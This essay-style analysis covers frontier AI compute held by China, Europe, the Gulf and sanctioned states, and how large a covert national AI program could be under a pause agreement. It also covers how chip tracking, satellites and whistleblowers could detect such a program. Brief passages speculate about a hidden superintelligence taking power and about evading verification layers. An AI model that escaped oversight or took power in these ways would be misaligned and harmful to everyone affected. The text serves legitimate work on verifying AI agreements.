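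Legal sales could add even more. Since January, the US government has considered applications to sell China the H200, a more advanced chip than it previously allowed. Exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress argues that such sales would add to China's compute without replacing Huawei's chips, because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand.

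Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, so Chinese designers had few customers until the controls gave them many more. The slowdown matters more for a project that needs a year of caution. But during a halt of several decades, like the one Scher and colleagues want, a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry could matter much more than the months the controls gained.

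### One large run on Chinese chips

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what China can already build with chips of its own design. It has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws 170 megawatts and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Together, its chips can perform up to 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

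Suppose China used the whole site for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 24 times the compute of GPT-4 and slightly more than that of Grok 3, the largest known run when Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025. Large training runs achieve only part of their chips' maximum speed, because the chips spend time waiting for data. With the 40 percent that Berg and Ho assume, the run would take

5 × 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 1.6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 7.8 million seconds,

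or about 90 days.

This is the favorable case. Many developers train at 16-bit precision because it is more reliable, but doing so would halve the speed and lengthen the run to about 180 days. If immature software also cut the chips to 25 percent of their maximum speed, the run would take about 290 days. The calculation ignores breakdowns and assumes that chips in several buildings can work together on one model. Huawei would also have to stop using the site for anything else.

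So China can probably match the largest run of mid-2025 on one site, but the largest runs have grown since then. If they have kept growing fourfold a year, the biggest is now about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run that size would take Horinger about a year and a half even in the favorable case. Colossus 2, the largest American data center, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity and could do it in less than six weeks.

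Several sites together would be faster. All the chips Huawei is making in 2026 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision, twice as much as that run needs. The Chinese government could therefore gather enough chips for one frontier run if it took them from other users and got them to work together. It would have far fewer chips left than its American competitors for experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

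Horinger also depends partly on foreign parts. It uses Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, but a teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. China could not easily build another center like it if those supplies stopped.

### Whether bridge powers could do it together

Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers "can feasibly produce frontier AI models" if they pool their resources. They put the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. On those figures, the EU has a fifteenth of American compute, which would put it about 13 months behind if it used its chips the way the Americans do.

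The EU does not control all of that compute. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and some of it may be in Europe. The memo advises the partnership to rely as little as possible on foreign companies' machines. The public supercomputers that members control are small. JUPITER has 24,000 graphics processors. If each performs like one H100, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 300 days at the same 40 percent utilization and 8-bit precision.

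The planned machines are much larger. According to the memo, five European "gigafactories" will each have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. The chips Nvidia is selling this year have, on average, about 3.9 times the computing power of an H100. With half a million of these, the five sites could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will need about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027. The partnership could then carry out one training run at the frontier if all five sites open on time, take part in the same run and turn other users away.

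Staying there would be harder, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The partnership would have to increase its purchases at that rate just to keep its share. The memo values the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion, roughly what it projects a single leading cluster will cost in 2028. It acknowledges keeping up with the frontier would probably require significantly more.

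The memo's evidence on talent is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues used Google Scholar profiles labeled "machine learning" and found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in other countries. Citations favor researchers with long publishing careers. They are a poor measure of who can keep a training run going on 100,000 chips, since companies often do not publish that work. Even if all 87 came home, the partnership would still need hundreds or thousands of engineers.

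National efforts so far give little reason for confidence. The memo itself describes national champions as "behind frontier" and their efforts as fragmented. South Korea, Europe and Britain together produced 17 notable language models in 2025, barely a quarter of China's total. Abecassis and colleagues cite the French company Mistral as proof that a developer can get close to the frontier on a smaller budget, but they say its models were still below it.

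A partnership might succeed where separate national efforts have failed, since it is meant to overcome their small budgets and scattered teams. The hardware plans make it plausible that the partnership could match the frontier with one model, using chips that the United States allows it to buy. There is no comparable support for the claim that it could keep up year after year.

Britain, Japan and India would have fewer resources if they worked alone. MUFG counts 2.7 million installed servers of all kinds in Britain, 2.2 million in Japan and 2.0 million in India, compared with 33.4 million in the United States and 21.2 million in China. Few of these servers are likely to be suitable for training, but running them in large numbers gives companies useful experience. A single country could pay for a center the size of Horinger, whose 170 megawatts is a small fraction of a large nuclear plant's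 output, but frontier training would probably have outgrown a center of that size by the time it opened.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and governments that can act quickly, but their AI infrastructure depends largely on partnerships with American companies. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, finds that these partnerships vary considerably in how much operational control the American side keeps and how much sovereignty the host has.

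That difference would matter if a Gulf state abstained from a joint project or withdrew from one. An American company running the data center could shut foreign researchers out remotely, but a host that ran it could keep using the chips until they wore out or became obsolete. A Gulf state with half a million modern chips under its own control would have about as much training compute as the five European gigafactories, and only one government would have to agree to use it. The state would still have to recruit most of its researchers from abroad.

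### Sanctioned states

Russia, Iran and North Korea are much further behind. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that American controls on advanced chips cover Russia and North Korea as well as China. Iran has been under broad American sanctions for decades.

Russia has the most experience of the three. In 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian companies Yandex and Sberbank had several AI machines among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Most of them used Nvidia's A100 chips, and the largest had about 1,600. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take that machine about 40 years. Neither Iran nor North Korea has shown a model close to the frontier.

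Smuggling could help these states, but they would need far more chips than the typical broker sells. One broker in Epoch AI's records allegedly moved 4,800 H100s with a resale value of $230 million. A state that bought them all would still need more than four years for the same run. Smuggling into China is much larger, partly because hundreds of companies there want the chips and a market of dealers serves them.

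Heim points out that a user can reach AI chips over the internet without owning any, so a sanctioned government might rent capacity through a front company. Rented capacity would be enough to adapt an open-weight model. Training a frontier model this way would be hard to hide, because it would occupy a large part of a provider's data center for months.

China could sell chips to its allies, but Huawei does not make enough to meet demand within China. For the next few years, Beijing would find it cheaper to give its allies access to finished models.

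### Which states need the project's permission

China is the only state outside an American-led project that could plausibly reach the frontier without the project's permission. It would still arrive late, and the work would be much harder without foreign components and rented chips. A partnership of bridge powers might reach the frontier once, if its suppliers allowed it. Its members would probably remain followers if they acted alone, and so would the Gulf states unless they gained control of much larger clusters. Sanctioned states would have to follow by adapting others' models.

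Whether the project could withhold permission depends on which countries are members. Nvidia is American, but TSMC makes its processors in Taiwan, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. If South Korea or the Netherlands stayed out, it could do more damage by selling to China than by training its own models.

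For example, Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign memory in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion, but Huawei wouldn't need to smuggle it if a country allowed the sale. By the rough arithmetic above, an elevenfold increase in all of China's compute would help it catch up by almost a year. The real gain would be smaller because China already has other chips.

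The project's control over suppliers would also weaken with time. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 without foreign memory, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times what Huawei is making now.

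## How large a covert national program could be

The directors of a joint project can test China's published models and estimate how many chips its companies own, but a state running a covert program keeps the program's existence secret. The directors therefore have to guess how many chips a government could hide and how much progress in AI it could make with them.

A program can be secret without being covert. If a member's army runs a classified AI laboratory but the member declares it, reports its chips and lets the others confirm that it obeys the limits, the other members know how large it is even if they never see its methods. Open defiance is also visible. When a state announces that it is leaving and begins a forbidden training run, the directors can estimate when the run will finish and decide whether to hurry, bargain or threaten. If the program is covert, they may keep testing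 patiently because they wrongly believe the project is still ahead.

A government could hide chips, or it could declare them and lie about what it runs on them. The estimates below are for hidden chips.

### How many chips a state could hide

The AI Futures Project's Plan A gives the most detailed estimate. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the group's policies. Under those assumptions, the group is 80 percent confident that China would end up with between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

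The result depends on these assumptions. A diversion could collect more chips if it began three years ahead or if the American government were careless. The range also excludes the possibility that China diverts more chips and accepts that Washington will notice.

In one branch of the scenario, the AI Futures Project assumes that a Chinese covert program has about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is 1/400 of the total, the same share as in the earlier catch-up examples.

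If the world total is 200 million, the group's 80 percent range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. A reader of its analysis put the median at 1.5 million, and the group accepted this figure in a reply, adding that it does not yet allow for the chance of discovery. The program in the scenario is only a third the size of this median. The 1.5 percent that Astral Codex Ten mentions would be 3 million, slightly above the top of the range, so it is better read as a cautious upper figure than as a best guess.

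China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. If that is still true when a deal begins, China would have to hide 14 percent of its compute to reach the top of the range, but only 2.5 percent to match the program in the scenario. The estimate does not cover an American program, which could be much larger. If the United States kept its present share and hid 2 percent of its chips, those chips would provide 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, about the top of the range.

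*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts instead from the chips missing from public records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, roughly 1.12 million are in the Chinese total and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

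The last step is a judgment, and the bound could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high, because the missing chips probably have many owners in many countries, and no single government could easily gather them. It could be too low, because a state could requisition chips from a company whose purchases are all on record, and the location of those chips may not be known. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to the facilities that house them, though it looked only for large facilities.

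A million chips would be 5 percent of the present total, well above the AI Futures Project's range, but the two figures measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure covers chips that nobody has traced using public information. The AI Futures Project estimates what China could hide from a government that is actively looking and, as Astral Codex Ten explains, can use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The smaller range is more relevant to a deal with strong enforcement, and the upper bound is a safer guide without it.

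The number of smuggled chips is not a measure of a covert program's size either. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China is larger than the number in the scenario's covert program, but ordinary companies presumably use most of them, and Beijing could declare them when a deal begins.

### What half a million chips could train

In 100 days, half a million H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 170 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, that is about as much compute as the largest run today.

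An open national project could be far larger than a covert one. Berg and Ho calculate that a consolidated American project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 60 times as large as a covert program's. A covert program could build a system like today's frontier system without help, but by 2029 that system would probably be well behind the frontier.

The size of the program also depends on when the deal begins. With about 20 million chips in the world, a 1/400 share would be 50,000 chips, which have less computing power than Huawei has at Horinger.

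### Why it might need more than a decade

In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in 2030, and continuing the race would have produced superintelligence in 2031. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worked out that the Chinese covert program seems to need until about 2043 to match top human experts and about 2044 to reach superintelligence. The commenter asked why one year's work should take the program more than ten years when it can read the research that Plan A makes public.

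The group replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert program has very little of it. In a race, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents, or 100 million, would be doing AI research and development. The covert program has 1/200 of that, so if research speed were proportional to compute, it would need 200 years to match one year of racing.

A covert program needs much less time than that because it can copy some methods and research speed probably falls less than compute does. Researchers with few chips can still choose their experiments well, and competing companies often repeat one another's work. The commenter's dates imply that research slows by a factor of about 14, which happens to be the square root of 200.

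The group's own model is more detailed, but as a rough rule, a program's speed grows with the square root of its number of chips. By this rule, a program with the median of 1.5 million chips would take about eight years to reproduce a year of racing, and one with 3 million would take less than six. Astral Codex Ten's claim that a state with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade therefore looks optimistic, though it could still be right if extra chips help less than the rule implies.

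Nearly all of the delay comes before the program has AI that can do its research. Once its AI matches top human experts in 2043, the program needs only about another year to reach superintelligence with the same half-million chips. The decade of safety therefore depends on the program having to build expert-level AI itself.

Under Plan A, companies would be running such models legally from the mid-2030s, and a covert program that stole the weights of one could skip most of the wait. It might also try to ask the legal models its research questions, though the group thinks monitoring would make this very hard to do unnoticed.

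Overall, the group estimates a 10 percent chance that a covert program like this would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert programs while writing the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. They think further work could improve the analysis a good deal.

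If the 10 percent is right, a program of this kind gives a careful project little reason to hurry. Ten percent spread evenly over ten years is a chance of about 0.09 percent a month. Even if all of it fell in the last two years, the chance in those years would be about 0.4 percent a month, about the same as for the outsider ten years behind in the earlier example.

### Why other calculations give shorter times

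If methods improve threefold a year, the catch-up formula implies that a program with 1/400 of the project's compute would need only 5.5 years, but that is the time to match an existing model.

Suppose the dangerous capability is one year of racing beyond the best model at the start of the deal. At the growth rates used earlier for China, reaching it takes 12 times as much effective compute as that model. If methods keep improving threefold a year, this adds a little over two years to the time a covert program needs.

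Comparing the covert program with the whole world exaggerates how far behind it would start, because no single company has all the world's chips before a deal. The group says a covert program would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. If that refers to the program with 500,000 chips, a leading laboratory would have 15 million, a plausible share of the world's 200 million. The program would then start 30-fold behind the company that trained the best model. It would start 400-fold behind only if one merged project had used all the world's chips to train that model.

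The following times come from the catch-up formula, not from the group's model. They account for the gap in chips and the extra year of racing.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Share that reaches the program | Time if it starts 30-fold behind | Time if it starts 400-fold behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | two-thirds | 22 years | 31 years |
| Threefold | two-thirds | 8 years | 11.5 years |
| Threefold | all | 5.4 years | 7.7 years |
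| Sixfold | all | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 16-fold | all | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

The group's estimate of more than a decade is plausible if the agreement slows research and some of the remaining research stays secret. If research continues at its normal pace and all of it leaks, the program needs only two to eight years. A project could safely take five years for caution in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

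People disagree about whether governments could slow research enough. One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts they could slow it by more than a factor of two. The critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model more pleasant to use, and academics gradually noticing that the model also seems smarter. By the time the American regulator makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

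Another commenter reports that a member of the group made a related concession on a podcast. He agreed that slowing research has to depend mainly on regulation, because making the results public would not discourage companies enough.

But a factor of two might be enough. If progress would otherwise be threefold a year, halving its logarithmic rate would reduce it to about 1.7-fold a year. If two-thirds of that progress leaked, a program that started 30-fold behind would need 16 years. If progress would otherwise be sixfold a year, the program would need just under 10 years. The critic's pessimism about regulators is therefore consistent with the group's estimate, except at the highest rates of progress.

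The table assumes that a leaked method helps the program immediately. In practice, the program would need to run its own experiments, which take chips away from training. If it set aside half its chips for them, it would lose about eight months, assuming threefold progress a year.

A covert program would also have to work without outside help on any method the agreement prohibits. The agreement could hardly stop a program that was already breaking it from recreating these methods, but legal laboratories would no longer be studying them, so the program would have much less new work to copy.

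The starting date of the deal affects these times too. The scenario's deal begins a year before AI can fully automate coding at a leading laboratory. The group thinks this leaves a comfortable margin and that an earlier start would leave a better one. It would worry much more about a deal that began after coding was automated, because a state could then enter it with models that already do a large part of the research.

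### A covert program during a complete halt

The danger from a covert program depends partly on the chips and models everyone else has. Under Plan A, the other countries keep adding chips and using legal models up to the level of the best humans, so a program that is still behind those models poses little threat. In a complete halt, a smaller and slower program might be enough to pose a threat.

When a commenter proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips and dismantling the factories that make them, the AI Futures Project responded by imagining a covert program with 100,000 GPUs. By 2040, after a decade of hidden work, the program has improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 and is a few years away from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years.

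An improvement of that size over ten years works out to only about 26 to 58 percent a year, far below the historical rate of threefold a year. But the program would still gain on everyone else, because nobody else would be making progress. The group offered this as an illustration and said it was not obvious how such a situation would end.

The commenter was less worried, partly because they believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use, and they could not recall the group's analysis mentioning this. If the program could not replace its chips, it might have few left by 2040. Even if only half failed every five years, a quarter would remain after ten. At 1.5-fold progress a year, losing three-quarters of its chips would set the program back by more than three years. Chip failure is a serious problem for any covert program that needs a decade, including the one in Plan A, unless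 it can keep acquiring chips after the deal begins.

The two sides also disagreed about what a hidden superintelligence could do. The commenter argued that it would need factories, robots and more chips to take power, unless it could build an invincible army in a basement. In a world that had given up advanced computing, other states would probably notice the factories, robots and chips and bomb them. Plan A, by contrast, would fill the world with robots and data centers that a superior AI might take over.

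This is a reasonable objection to measuring the danger by chips alone. A complete halt makes it easier for a small program to get ahead, while Plan A might make it easier for a program to turn a lead into power. A joint project would have to consider both when estimating D, the harm if the covert program finishes first.

### A method that needs few chips

All of these time estimates rest on the assumption that AI will continue to need a great deal of compute. One reader challenged this by comparing the program's chips with human brains. If a brain performs the equivalent of a thousand trillion operations per second, roughly what one H100 can do, the reader argued, the median covert program would have enough computing power for at least 1.5 million brains. If the program knew how to simulate a brain, it could run one at 100 times normal speed and give it 25 years of experience in three months.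 It could run 15,000 copies at that speed and train them in different fields.

The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and the argument shows only that the program might have enough chips if it had the right method, which it would still have to discover. Someone on the group's side of the discussion replied that sudden design breakthroughs that work with far less compute than frontier systems use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and an agreement would not obviously give them more resources. The same person acknowledged that progress in neuroscience might make such a design easier to find.

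Past breakthroughs have been rare, which is fair evidence that one is unlikely in any particular year. It is weaker evidence about a halt of several decades, because researchers would have much longer to find one. A covert program with half a million chips could use a method that helps only in large training runs, so it would not need one that works on a handful of chips. A new design that needed 100 times less compute than today's would take a program from 30-fold behind a leading laboratory's old model to about threefold ahead of it.

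## Finding covert programs, and racing against imaginary ones

The directors of a joint project could overlook a covert program, but they could also mistakenly believe that one exists and launch an unsafe system to beat it.

The delay rule gives a rough estimate of the harm from both errors. With the earlier values, the project's own risk is 20 percent and falls by a point a month, and D is 0.6. If a covert program would have a 6 percent chance per month of finishing first, the pressure from it would be 2.4 points a month. Directors who think there is a 50 percent chance that the program exists will count half of that, 1.2 points, and launch at once because this exceeds the one-point monthly reduction in their own risk. If there is no program, they have accepted a 20 percent chance of catastrophe when ten more months of work would have halved it. Directors who put the chance at 10 percent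 will count only 0.24 points and keep testing. If the program does exist, each month of waiting adds a net 1.4 points of risk, at least at first.

### Traces of a hidden program

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track AI chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers, because a few factories make nearly all the chips, while a developer can spread one training run over many modest buildings. Inspectors would count the declared chips, install cameras to check that none are removed, and track each new chip from the factory.

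If the tracking works, a covert program can use only chips that its government hid before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to hold up even if better methods reduce the number of chips a violation takes, because inspectors follow each chip separately. Searching for hidden chips gets harder, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building. These are their figures for sites that nobody is trying to hide:

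| Chips on site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite can photograph | Others with similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on such a small building | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centers, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
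| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of American businesses |

The conclusion that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more rests mainly on one open-source image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Even a site that analysts have found can be hard to measure. Epoch AI says a data center's true cooling capacity could be twice or half what its model estimates, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If the chip count were off by the same factor and methods improved threefold a year, the directors' estimate of the catch-up time would be off by about seven and a half months.

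A state can also hide a site, for instance by generating its own electricity so that no utility has a record of it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers putting 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. This is technically feasible, but large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. That work is extremely difficult underwater, and underwater microphones might detect it. A data center in an old mine would be much easier to service, and its construction could pass for ordinary digging, though it might be easier to find once it was running.

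Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state would struggle to conceal 100,000 chips in one place, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites holding 10,000 to 100,000. The half-million chips in the Plan A scenario would fill between five and fifty such sites.

A covert program's staff may be harder to hide than its buildings. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does. The regulator gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. If 500 people know about a program and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 39 percent in the first year and 92 percent within five years. But a program that uses AI systems for most of its research would need fewer people, and copies of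 a model are much harder to find than researchers.

Inspectors could demand to see a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, and the host cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used it. Intelligence agencies can search for unusual hiring or chip rentals without anyone's permission. Scher still thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only its chips and data centers leave much physical trace.

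### How layers of detection combine

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification that they consider largely independent. The three technical layers are security features built into AI chips, taps on the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. In principle, each complete layer could verify compliance on its own.

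Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources. The members of an exclusive project could therefore check today that it was using their chips as promised, but not that every member was obeying the ban on other development.

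A sensor has to be attached to a chip, so the technical layers are most useful against a state that declares its data centers but lies about what they do. Undeclared sites probably have to be found mainly through the layers that depend on people.

Suppose a project relies on three detection methods, such as satellites, whistleblowers and intercepted messages, and each misses half of all covert programs. If they fail independently, all three miss a program only 12.5 percent of the time (½ × ½ × ½).

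But a state could defeat all three by putting the program on a closed military base with its own power plant and letting nobody leave or call home. Suppose 30 percent of covert programs are so well hidden that every layer misses them, and each layer misses 29 percent of the others. Each layer still misses half of all programs, but the three together now miss 32 percent. A fourth layer of the same kind would only lower that to 30 percent. The project would gain more from a layer that works differently, such as chip records from before the base was closed.

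A search that finds nothing is still useful because it lowers the estimated chance that a covert program exists. Directors who start at 50 percent should drop to 11 percent if the three layers are independent, or to 24 percent if they tend to fail together. The pressure they count then falls from 1.2 points a month to about 0.3 or 0.6, respectively, which is low enough for them to keep testing.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer has a 10 percent chance of reporting a program when there is none, three independent layers will raise at least one false alarm 27 percent of the time. If the directors start at even odds that a program exists, one alarm with the other two layers silent should raise their estimate only to 61 percent. Two or more alarms should raise it to 95 percent, but if they come from the same informant, they count for little more than one.

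### Whether states would simply cheat

Critics of MIRI's draft agreement say that states would sign it and start covert programs anyway. MIRI starts its reply by accepting that some chips would escape monitoring. One of its researchers guesses that the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and it should fall as hidden chips wear out. The top of that range is the size of the covert program in Plan A.

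The state would also need skilled researchers. The same researcher guesses that methods would improve about a third as fast as they do now if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work. Governments could track 500 known people much more easily than every building that might contain chips.

A state might instead scatter its chips over thousands of sites, each below the agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and train one model over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original draft left this option open. MIRI has since added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per unregistered site. It calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many sites.

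Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI argues that no state could be sure every technician would keep quiet. If each of 30,000 sites had a one-in-10,000 chance of exposure per year, there would be a 95 percent chance each year that at least one would be exposed. One discovery might not reveal the network, though, because the owner could deny that the chips were part of anything larger. Inspectors would then have to trace the site's connections, which the state could disguise.

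In the other half of its reply, MIRI expects leaders who fear that superintelligence would kill everyone to keep demanding more intrusive inspections until they are satisfied, and to threaten any state that refuses. This is plausible, but if the members of a joint project are only moderately worried, they may accept a gap in verification rather than quarrel over it.

During a long halt, governments would also become less sure of what a covert program could have achieved. To find out, they might run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a covert program could have. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this idea, because it resembles the way companies test their own security by attacking it but could produce a dangerous system to keep up with a rival that does not exist.

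### Programs that governments missed

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and soon afterwards built up a huge secret weapons program under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The convention did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

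Tens of thousands of people worked in the program. If each had had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of reporting it, somebody would almost certainly have done so in the first year. But many knew only their own part of the work, and talking was very dangerous. In a closed state, an employee's yearly chance of reporting a program can evidently be far below one in a thousand.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its declared sites without finding a violation. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb elsewhere. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made it accept inspectors with much wider powers. With the help of a defector, the inspectors uncovered a program with thousands of staff.

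One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium used giant electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had. Western analysts had not expected anyone to return to such an inefficient method. A covert AI program might similarly escape notice if it used hardware that leading developers ignore. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis.

### Rivals that were further behind than they seemed

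*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes how the United States has twice rushed to build weapons because it misjudged a rival. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. A secret American estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40.

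Photographs from the first American spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, had done much to settle the question. The Army and Navy had doubted that there was a missile gap, but nobody with influence listened. The Air Force, which wanted the new missiles, had given the highest estimates.

American analysts had underestimated Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again. In October 2002 they made the opposite mistake, judging that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. UN inspectors returned in November, and in early March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of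 banned weapons.

Much of the evidence that Iraq had biological weapons came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made up his story. His claims reached American analysts in about a hundred separate reports. Analysts who were already convinced could also take a search that found nothing as a sign of skillful hiding. The directors of a joint project could guard against this by deciding before each search how much finding nothing should lower their estimate of the chance that a covert program exists.

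A rival may also encourage the mistake. Iraq's government left some doubt about its weapons, partly to deter Iran. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. If a joint project responded to a bluff by launching early, it could lose more than money. A bluff about a secret program would be especially hard to expose, because outsiders would have no published model to test.

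### Why the Manhattan Project continued

Most of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In June 1942, however, Hitler decided against a crash program. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists involved thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Belfield and Ruhl still think the American scientists were right to go ahead that year, given how little they knew. But better intelligence could have freed vast resources for the rest of the war effort, and without the American project the Soviet Union could not have stolen the secrets that helped it build a bomb so quickly.

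In November 1944, Alsos, an American mission that followed the Allied armies, captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg which indicated that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their own bomb in July.

By then the project had taken on other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent nearly $2 billion on the bomb. Some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to beat. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, had said months earlier that its main purpose was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat thought some colleagues who stayed wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the Pacific, and some worried about their careers.

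A joint AI project could outlast its rivals in much the same way. Its staff would have careers in it, its suppliers would have contracts, and member governments might want its systems for power over other states. All of them could defend a fast schedule more easily if they believed a rival was close behind. A member with its own covert program would instead want everyone to believe that no such programs existed.

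For both reasons, the people who estimate how close outsiders are should not depend on the project or on a single member for their budgets, and every member should see where the estimators disagree. The founders could write down which findings about outsiders would require the directors to reconsider their schedule. Such a rule would have forced a review of the Manhattan Project in November 1944, eight months before the first test. The work might well have continued after the review because Japan was still fighting, but somebody would have had to defend its new purpose openly.

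### Perceived races in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. They can do research openly or in secret, negotiate, spy on one another and attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

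The facilitators found that powerful players are easily tempted to treat AI as a race and neglect the dangers they share. Deception was common. A company might sign a treaty against further research and carry on in secret. Players agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat.

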